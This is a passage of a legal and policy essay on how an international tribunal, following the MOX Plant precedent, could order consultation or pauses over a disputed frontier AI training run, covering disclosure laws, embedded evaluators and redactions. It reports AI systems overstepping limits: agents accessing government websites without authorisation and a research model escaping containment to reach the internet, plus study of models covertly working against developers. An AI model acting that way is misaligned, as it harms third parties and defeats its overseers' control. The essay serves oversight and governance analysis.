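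Members of the European Union do have a compulsory court, the one that ruled against Ireland in 2006. One member can sue another there for breaking EU law, and the court can order interim measures. In May 2021 it ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint that Poland had extended the mine's permit without a proper environmental assessment. Poland kept mining, and the court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. On a rather similar complaint from Ireland, ITLOS had ordered cooperation but not suspension.

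An AI case would be harder to frame. The EU AI Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, and it has the European Commission supervise general-purpose models. A member state that objected to a training run in Paris would have to identify a duty that fell on the French government rather than on the company or the Commission.

Stronger treaties exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to verify the limits. Under such a treaty, governments would argue mostly about whether a run was too large, which is easier to settle than how dangerous it is. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,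 has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, but this policy position creates no legal duty.

The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI without American or Chinese consent, as it did on climate change. The climate opinion took about 28 months, much longer than a training run. The court also cannot use an advisory opinion to order anyone to consult.

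### Does the duty to prevent harm cover AI training?

A state that found a court would also need to identify a rule that the other state, such as Britain or Japan, had broken. The most likely candidate is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which isn't confined to pollution. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in Albanian waters, on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

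Legal debate about how far this duty extends to computers has mainly concerned cyberattacks. In *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argue that states already have several overlapping duties to protect others from digital harm, because general rules of international law apply to new technologies unless states exclude them. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that it regarded due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. On this view, a government has to take reasonable care over dangerous training runs on its territory even without a special AI treaty.

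The British government disagreed in a 2021 statement, noting that states had described due diligence in cyberspace as a non-binding norm and concluding that there was too little state practice to establish a customary rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, takes a position in between. The group accepted that a state must act against seriously harmful cyber operations from its territory once it knows about them, but most members rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. An objecting state would usually want to prevent harm that had not yet begun, so the manual would give it little support.

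The prevention articles of 2001 cover harm that has not begun, but the International Law Commission limited them to physical consequences in order to exclude the cross-border effects of economic and social policy. A government's claim about lost jobs or political influence would therefore probably fail. A claim about an engineered disease or damage to a power grid would be stronger, because that harm is physical. But physical harm would usually occur only after someone misused the model or the model acted outside its instructions, and a court might decide that the harm came from those later events and not from the training.

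Some harm can occur before release, which shortens this chain. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. A system under a developer's control can therefore affect computers elsewhere without any outsider misusing it, although unauthorised access is not physical damage. No international court appears to have applied the prevention duty to AI, so a government relying on that duty would be bringing a test case.

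### What governments receive

Three American states require large AI developers to disclose safety information. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and the text of California's law.

| Law | What the developer must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services; summaries for the same office of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | In force since January 2026; incident reports within 15 days; summaries normally every three months |
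| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents to the state | From 1 January 2027; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The summaries of internal risks are most relevant to a dispute about training because they concern models the public has not seen, but Californian officials keep them confidential. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The requirement to justify redactions would have been useful to Ireland when it sought the consultants' reports on the MOX plant.

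SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not list foreign governments as recipients. The Irish or Canadian government, for example, can read what a company publishes but has no right under the law to the rest. SB 53 also does not require a company to announce a run before starting it.

The European Commission has the clearest foreign right to information about American models. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the company learns that it will. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model and impose fines. It must protect trade secrets, and national governments have no automatic right to see what it receives. Its powers depend on the company offering the model in Europe, so they would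 probably not cover a model trained and used only in the United States.

American companies do take these duties into account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet both California's law and the AI Act's code of practice. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Which models it applies to depends on the computing thresholds in these laws, whereas the company's older internal rules can apply to a smaller model if it seems dangerous.

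On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the signatories, while the United States, China, Google and Meta are not. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they did not agree on deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory government could cite the promise of alerts in a diplomatic complaint, but it would learn of an incident only afterwards, and only if the company or the other government considered it serious.

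### Evaluators at Anthropic

The most detailed outside scrutiny comes from private organisations that companies let in by agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's last checkpoint (a saved state from which training can resume), shortly before release. A test at that stage comes too late to influence the run and can miss dangers that arise while the company uses the model internally.

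In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company supplied six evaluators with equipment and workspace. The evaluators may publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), although Anthropic can require redactions.

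Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A foreign government worried about a run would want that compute and training information. Anthropic also works with the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

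On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

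A reader therefore knows roughly how much is missing, which Ireland often did not in 2001. But the reader still has to trust METR's judgment, because outsiders cannot check the conclusions against the evidence. Redaction mattered less in an earlier METR study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

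### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports |
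| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
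| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, in order to monitor and correct training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR's assignment is the closest to what an objecting state would want, because it concerns one specific run and METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

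Contact with staff is one of the main limits. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

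Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

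Transluce, which accepts no payment for the work, must show OpenAI its report before release, and OpenAI can request redactions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears complaints about access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

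*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but it could also delay a warning to another government. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. Apollo's four-month pilot and Transluce's six-week pilot fall well short of this, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

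Neither company's published terms give a foreign government a right to information. A foreign government can read the public reports when they appear, with the same redactions as everyone else.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) described this as a two-week pause.

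In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the mechanism for stopping the model failed during the incident.

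OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. The paper describes two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

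OpenAI's eleven-day halt is good evidence that a leading company can interrupt frontier training and restart it. It is weaker evidence about a pause that a court or foreign government might order, because OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

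## A consultation order applied to a disputed training run

In a hypothetical dispute, State A and State B have both accepted a tribunal with powers like those in article 290 of UNCLOS. A company in State B is 30 days into a 120-day training run when State A asks the tribunal to suspend it. State A argues that the model could escape its developer's control during training, that someone could steal or misuse the finished model, and that the model could cause harm after release. The timeline below follows the pace of the MOX case.

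| Day of the run | Event | MOX equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | State A starts arbitration and demands a suspension | 25 October 2001 |
| 30 | State A applies for interim measures | 9 November 2001 |
| 40–41 | Hearing | 19–20 November 2001 |
| 54 | Order | 3 December 2001 |
| 68 | First reports on compliance | 17 December 2001 |
| 114–141 | Arbitrators take office | February 2002 |
| 120 | Run ends | None |
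| 622 | Arbitrators first review compliance | 24 June 2003 |

The run would be 45 per cent complete when the order came. The arbitrators would take office between six days before the run ended and three weeks afterwards. Their first review of whether the governments had cooperated would come more than sixteen months after the run ended.

State A would also have to learn of the run within about two weeks of its start. To apply on day 30, it would have to begin arbitration by about day 15, because article 290 imposes a two-week wait. Ireland had eight years' notice of the MOX plant, but a state might get none of a training run. California's law, for example, does not require a company to announce one. An AI treaty modelled on article 290 would need to require that large runs be announced in advance, or many requests would come too late.

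### How long frontier runs take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, lists training times up to July 2025. Training took 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3, the largest run on the list. LG's much smaller EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days. By these figures, 120 days is a little long for a frontier run.

Runs may have become longer since then. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had lengthened by about 40 per cent a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with improved chips and algorithms. Its central estimate is that runs will reach this limit in May 2027, which implies that they last about seven months today. That figure may be too high, given the 90 days for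 Grok 3.

In a seven-month run, the order would come a quarter of the way through, and the arbitrators would take office with at least a third of the run left. The judges would have less reason to suspend the run, because the arbitrators could still do so. A 120-day run is therefore a harder test of a consultation order, and the published figures show that a run of that length is realistic.

### Would the alleged harms be urgent?

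ITLOS asked whether harmful or prejudicial action was likely before the arbitrators took office. In 2001 that period covered the first seven weeks of a plant that Britain expected to run for years, so the arbitrators could still prevent most of the harm Ireland feared. In the example, the same period would cover all or nearly all of the remaining training run. Judges who refused a suspension because the arbitrators would soon take office would in practice let the company finish the model.

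That does not settle the matter, because an unused model on a secure server harms nobody. The judges would have to consider each alleged harm separately.

In practice, a model can escape containment only once its developer lets it act, for example by running code. During pretraining, the first stage, it only learns to predict text. Suppose the company plans 90 days of pretraining, then 30 days of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions. The danger would begin on day 90, at least 24 days before the arbitrators took office, and so within the period that counts.

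State A would have better evidence of risk than Ireland had. TechSpot reported that in OpenAI's containment failure of September 2026, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. An incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face had already shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

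State B could repeat Treves's point about Ireland's evidence. Past incidents show what other models did, perhaps at another company, but State A would have to show what this model was likely to do between day 90 and day 141. The damage in September was also limited, since the model involved had contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. On this evidence, the MOX reasoning would support refusing to suspend the run on day 54, when the model could not yet act.

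The same reasoning could support a restriction from day 90. Mensah's qualification about foreseeable later harm did not help Ireland, but it would help State A, because the arbitrators could not undo an escape. If State B's company promised to train the model offline and let independent experts test the containment first, the judges would have little reason to order more. If the company refused, they could postpone reinforcement learning without interrupting pretraining.

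Model weights could be stolen at any time during a run, because the company saves checkpoints throughout and each one contains a full set. Mensah's point applies here too, since no arbitrator could get every stolen copy back. However, a suspension would do little to prevent theft, because the checkpoint from day 54 would stay on the company's servers, where thieves could still reach it. The suspension would only stop the model from improving. The judges could protect State A better by ordering stronger security or accepting a promise that no copy would leave a named data centre. State A might also struggle to show that theft was likely, because State B would probably keep its security measures secret, as Britain did at Sellafield.

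The finished model could not be misused before day 120. If the arbitrators took office on day 114, they could deal with any misuse, which supports refusal. If they took office on day 141, there would be a three-week gap in which the model could be misused. ITLOS counted up to the latest possible date in 2001, so the judges would have to consider this gap. State B could close it by promising that nobody would use the model until the arbitrators were in place, much as Britain promised not to export MOX fuel before October 2002.

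How firm that promise needed to be would depend on what the model could do, and a developer may have evidence of this well before release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. If State B's company had similar evidence on day 54, the judges should not let the run continue based on a vague statement of intentions.

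Harm after release is the weakest ground for a suspension. The arbitrators could forbid the release at any time before it happened, and the promise about access would cover the three-week gap. That promise would have to include use by the company's own staff, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the risk processes in its governance framework covered models it had released but only some internal ones.

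State A could also copy Ireland's procedural claim and argue that State B should have assessed the run and consulted State A beforehand. It would be too late to do this for pretraining by the time State A applied. But an assessment before reinforcement learning would still be possible on day 54, though no longer on day 90. ITLOS never explained why losing the chance for a prior assessment was not urgent, and the Pulp Mills judgment has since strengthened the procedural argument. This is probably State A's best ground for a short pause, because State A would have to show a credible risk but not prove that the model was dangerous.

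### What could a later ruling undo?

A training run is easier to stop than the MOX plant was. The company can save a checkpoint, use its chips for something else and resume later, as OpenAI did after its eleven-day halt. If the arbitrators eventually ruled against State B, the company could delete the partly trained model at almost no cost and would face nothing like the MOX plant's £800 million clean-up.

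The main harm from a pause is lost time. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, after a 30-day pause, a competitor starting a new run could get about 9 per cent more from the same computation. If the pause lasted from day 54 to day 141, the difference would be about 30 per cent, and if it lasted until the arbitrators' first review on day 622, it would be more than fivefold. The company could adopt some of the improvements when it resumed, but after a year and a half it would almost certainly start again with a new model, so a suspension that long would amount to cancelling the run.

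Letting the run continue also has irreversible effects. Once somebody copies the weights to a computer outside State B's control, a court order cannot bring them back. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them. A published training method cannot be recalled either. Even if the company publishes nothing, its engineers will have learned what works, and they could use that knowledge in the next run after a court ordered the finished model deleted.

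An order to stop on day 54 would interrupt pretraining, which the company could later abandon with little loss, and would leave the existing weights exposed to theft. The judges would do better to concentrate on the steps that nobody can undo, which are reinforcement learning with access to tools, any transfer of the weights outside the data centre, publication and release.

The company would spend money on training either way, so it would have more to lose from a ban after day 120 than on day 54. As with the MOX plant, the judges should rule out in advance any argument based on money the company spends after the order.

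### What the two governments would have to do

ITLOS told Ireland and Britain to exchange information, monitor risks and devise preventive measures. In the example of the disputed training run, the order could specify what each duty requires and by when.

| Duty in the 2001 order | Equivalent for the training run | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange further information about possible consequences | State B gives independent experts the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a description of the safeguards against escape and theft, and the company's written argument that continuing is safe. State A gives its evidence for each alleged danger. | Day 61, a week after the order |
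| Monitor risks or effects | The experts test new checkpoints for skills such as hacking, helping to make a pathogen and evading oversight. They also see the records of containment alerts. State B tells State A about any escape or theft. | Tests every two weeks; incidents within 24 hours |
| Devise measures to prevent pollution, "as appropriate" | The governments agree on conditions for reinforcement learning, use by staff, and release or any transfer of the weights. | Before each stage, so day 90 for reinforcement learning |

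METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much information a company can give to outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this information, which includes test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, interviews with staff, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power. The experts in the example would need less, because they would be examining one run instead of the whole company's research.

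A company can also release some measurements without explaining how it trained its models. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. During a disputed run, State A could use a figure like this to see whether the model was improving unusually fast. The figure would not show whether the model could break into a power company's computers, so the experts would still have to test for that directly.

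The written argument would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. So the judges could require the document by day 90 but should not expect it to be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

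Somebody independent would have to check it. In May, METR (2026) found that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. State A's officials might miss a flaw like that, particularly if they saw only a shortened version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two, but the private version said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The experts should therefore read the internal version of every document.

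Monitoring would do little for State A if reports of incidents arrived months late. TechSpot reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. A similar three-month delay would last almost as long as the whole training run in the example.

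The governments could base the preventive measures on stages that companies already recognise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. At each stage, the governments would decide which test results were acceptable and what the company had to do if a result was unacceptable. ITLOS's phrase "as appropriate" would leave too much open, since State B could say that no measure was appropriate.

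State B would also need legal power over the company. The British government owned BNFL and could tell it what to disclose, whereas most leading AI companies are private. If State B had no law that let it demand test results or delay a stage of training, it could promise cooperation in good faith and still fail to deliver. The treaty would therefore have to require each member to pass such a law before any dispute arose.

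### What State A would gain

Before any dispute starts, governments are more likely to accept a tribunal that usually orders talks than one that usually stops projects. In the MOX case, even the British judge voted for consultation. The example assumes that State B has also accepted a power to suspend training. A government with a leading AI company might well refuse that, but it might agree to a narrower treaty that limited the judges to ordering consultation and a 30-day pause.

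State B might consent only because the remedy was too weak to matter. Still, the access Ireland eventually got to Sellafield suggests that information is worth having even without the power to stop a project. But Ireland had years to get that access and State A would have weeks, so a treaty limited to talks would be much less useful for AI than talks were for the plant.

The remedy would also be a small burden for a company running a frontier data centre, and training can continue during the consultation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

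But METR needed 78 days. If the experts in the example began on the day of the order and took as long, they would finish on day 132, after the run had ended. So they would have to answer a narrower question, such as whether the containment was good enough for reinforcement learning, and give an interim answer before day 90.

Their findings could justify a later halt. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had trouble establishing that.

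A finding like this would help State A because the judges would not have to be persuaded to adopt a new safety standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that developers' own policies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards are inadequate. State A could argue that State B's company had met those conditions and was continuing development anyway. Ireland could not make this argument because BNFL had not said in advance what discharge or accident would make it close the plant.

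The evidence would still have to reach the judges in time. If State A found something alarming in the day 68 reports and filed a new request that day, a second case that moved as fast as the MOX Plant case would produce an order on day 92. That is 28 days before the end of the run but two days after reinforcement learning began. The judges would have to either act faster the second time or make the company wait to start reinforcement learning. Acting faster seems possible because they would already know the case.

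### Would talks just give the company time?

The company would gain from each day of talks, because the run would continue. It could also speed up the run, since a developer can add newly acquired chips partway through with some engineering effort, according to Epoch AI. If the company doubled its chips on day 54 without losing efficiency, it would finish the remaining 36 days of pretraining in 18. Reinforcement learning could then begin on day 72, four days after the first reports. The judges could tie the duties to stages of training instead of dates, so that the experts had to see the safety case before reinforcement learning began, however early that was.

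A more serious danger is that the talks would replace restraint. In the MOX case, Britain gave Ireland meetings, visits and data but announced no new limit on how it ran the plants, and ministers could cite the contact as evidence of good relations. A government hosting an AI company could do the same for 66 days, after which the model would be finished.

The judges could make this tactic less attractive by deciding in advance what would happen if the talks failed. If the company had to wait until the governments agreed on conditions, State B would have a reason to settle before day 90. State A might then prolong the wait by refusing every proposal, so the wait would need a time limit, and the judges would have to be available to rule on whether State B's offer was adequate. These additions would greatly weaken the objection, but it remains a good argument against an order as minimal as the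 one in 2001.

Disclosure could also help competing developers, and this concern can limit what outsiders learn. In its assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public could read this conclusion but not most of the key evidence behind it, which Anthropic had redacted. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

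State A should take that concern seriously. If it fears that AI is advancing too fast, it won't want to spread methods that would let more companies build dangerous models. It may also have AI companies of its own, and State B could reasonably suspect it of wanting to help them.

However, these are reasons to keep the evidence from the public, and METR's staff did see it. The experts in the example could read such evidence under confidentiality undertakings, as Ireland's lawyers did in the OSPAR case, and tell both governments what they concluded and how far that conclusion depended on secret material. Mowshowitz accepts redactions in exchange for a public report, but argues that the US Congress should see the full version. The same distinction between public and confidential access would work between states.

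Secrecy would still make mistakes harder to find. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. If a single organisation interpreted such evidence in private, nobody else could challenge its interpretation. Each government could therefore nominate one expert, and the judges could appoint a third. The three experts would have to explain any disagreement in a confidential report to the judges.

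State B could also complain that checks on its company would help rivals elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar argument, according to the ai-today.org article *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It said that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and it wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds, though it did not specify exact thresholds. The judges in the example could reduce the unfairness by requiring State A to accept the same checks on any comparable run in its own territory. The 2001 order also bound both governments, although Ireland had no plant to inspect.

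### Four possible orders

The judges would have at least four options on day 54. In the table, a short standstill means delaying the start of reinforcement learning by up to 30 days while pretraining continues.

| Order | When it takes effect | Burden on State B and the company | Protection for State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation alone | Talks start on day 54 and information arrives by day 61 | Staff time and confidential disclosure | State A learns about the risks, but the company can ignore its concerns |
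| Consultation with binding assurances | Possibly at the hearing on days 40–41, when State B can offer them | Limits that State B has accepted, such as offline training and no early release | Good against early release; against escape and theft, it depends on whether the safeguards work |
| Consultation with a short standstill | Day 54 for the talks, day 90 for the standstill | No delay if the governments agree by day 90, otherwise up to 30 days | Experts can check the containment before the model is able to act; little extra protection against theft |
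| Full suspension | Day 54 | 60 to 87 days' delay until the arbitrators take office, and possibly much longer | The best protection against escape, but thieves could still take the existing checkpoint |

Consultation alone is closest to what ITLOS ordered, and it would suit a run that both governments considered fairly safe. It would be a poor choice if State A had credible evidence of danger, because the order would guarantee only information before day 90, and State A would have no way to act on it in time.

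Assurances would add a lot and be easy to give. State B can offer them during the hearing, two weeks before the order, and a company that already trains its models offline loses nothing by promising to continue. The judges should write them into the operative part of the order, with end dates and a duty to report any breach, because the wording of Britain's assurances in 2001 was open to dispute. But a promise of good containment is only as reliable as the containment itself, which can fail without the company intending it, as when OpenAI's model reached the internet in September.

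A short standstill deals with that problem better. The governments would have 36 days to agree before the standstill delayed anything. If they failed and State A went back to the judges on day 90, a ruling at the MOX pace would come on day 114, six days before the standstill's 30-day limit expired. The company would lose at most a month, and the run would end by day 150. An order like this has some precedent in the Ghana case, where ITLOS stopped new drilling but let existing work continue.

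Full suspension would give State A more protection against an escape, but only if the existing safeguards were so weak, or the model so capable, that even pretraining was dangerous. The run could not end before day 180, and if the arbitrators kept the suspension in place for as long as the MOX case lasted, the company would abandon the model. The judges would need much stronger evidence to order full suspension than to order a pause before one stage. They might have it if the model had already escaped once or independent tests showed that nobody could reliably stop it.

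In this example, the best order would be a short standstill combined with binding assurances on security and release. If State B refused to hand over the test results, the judges could extend the standstill until it did, and the company would lose training time in the meantime. In 2001, by contrast, Britain kept most of its figures secret and the plant still started on schedule.
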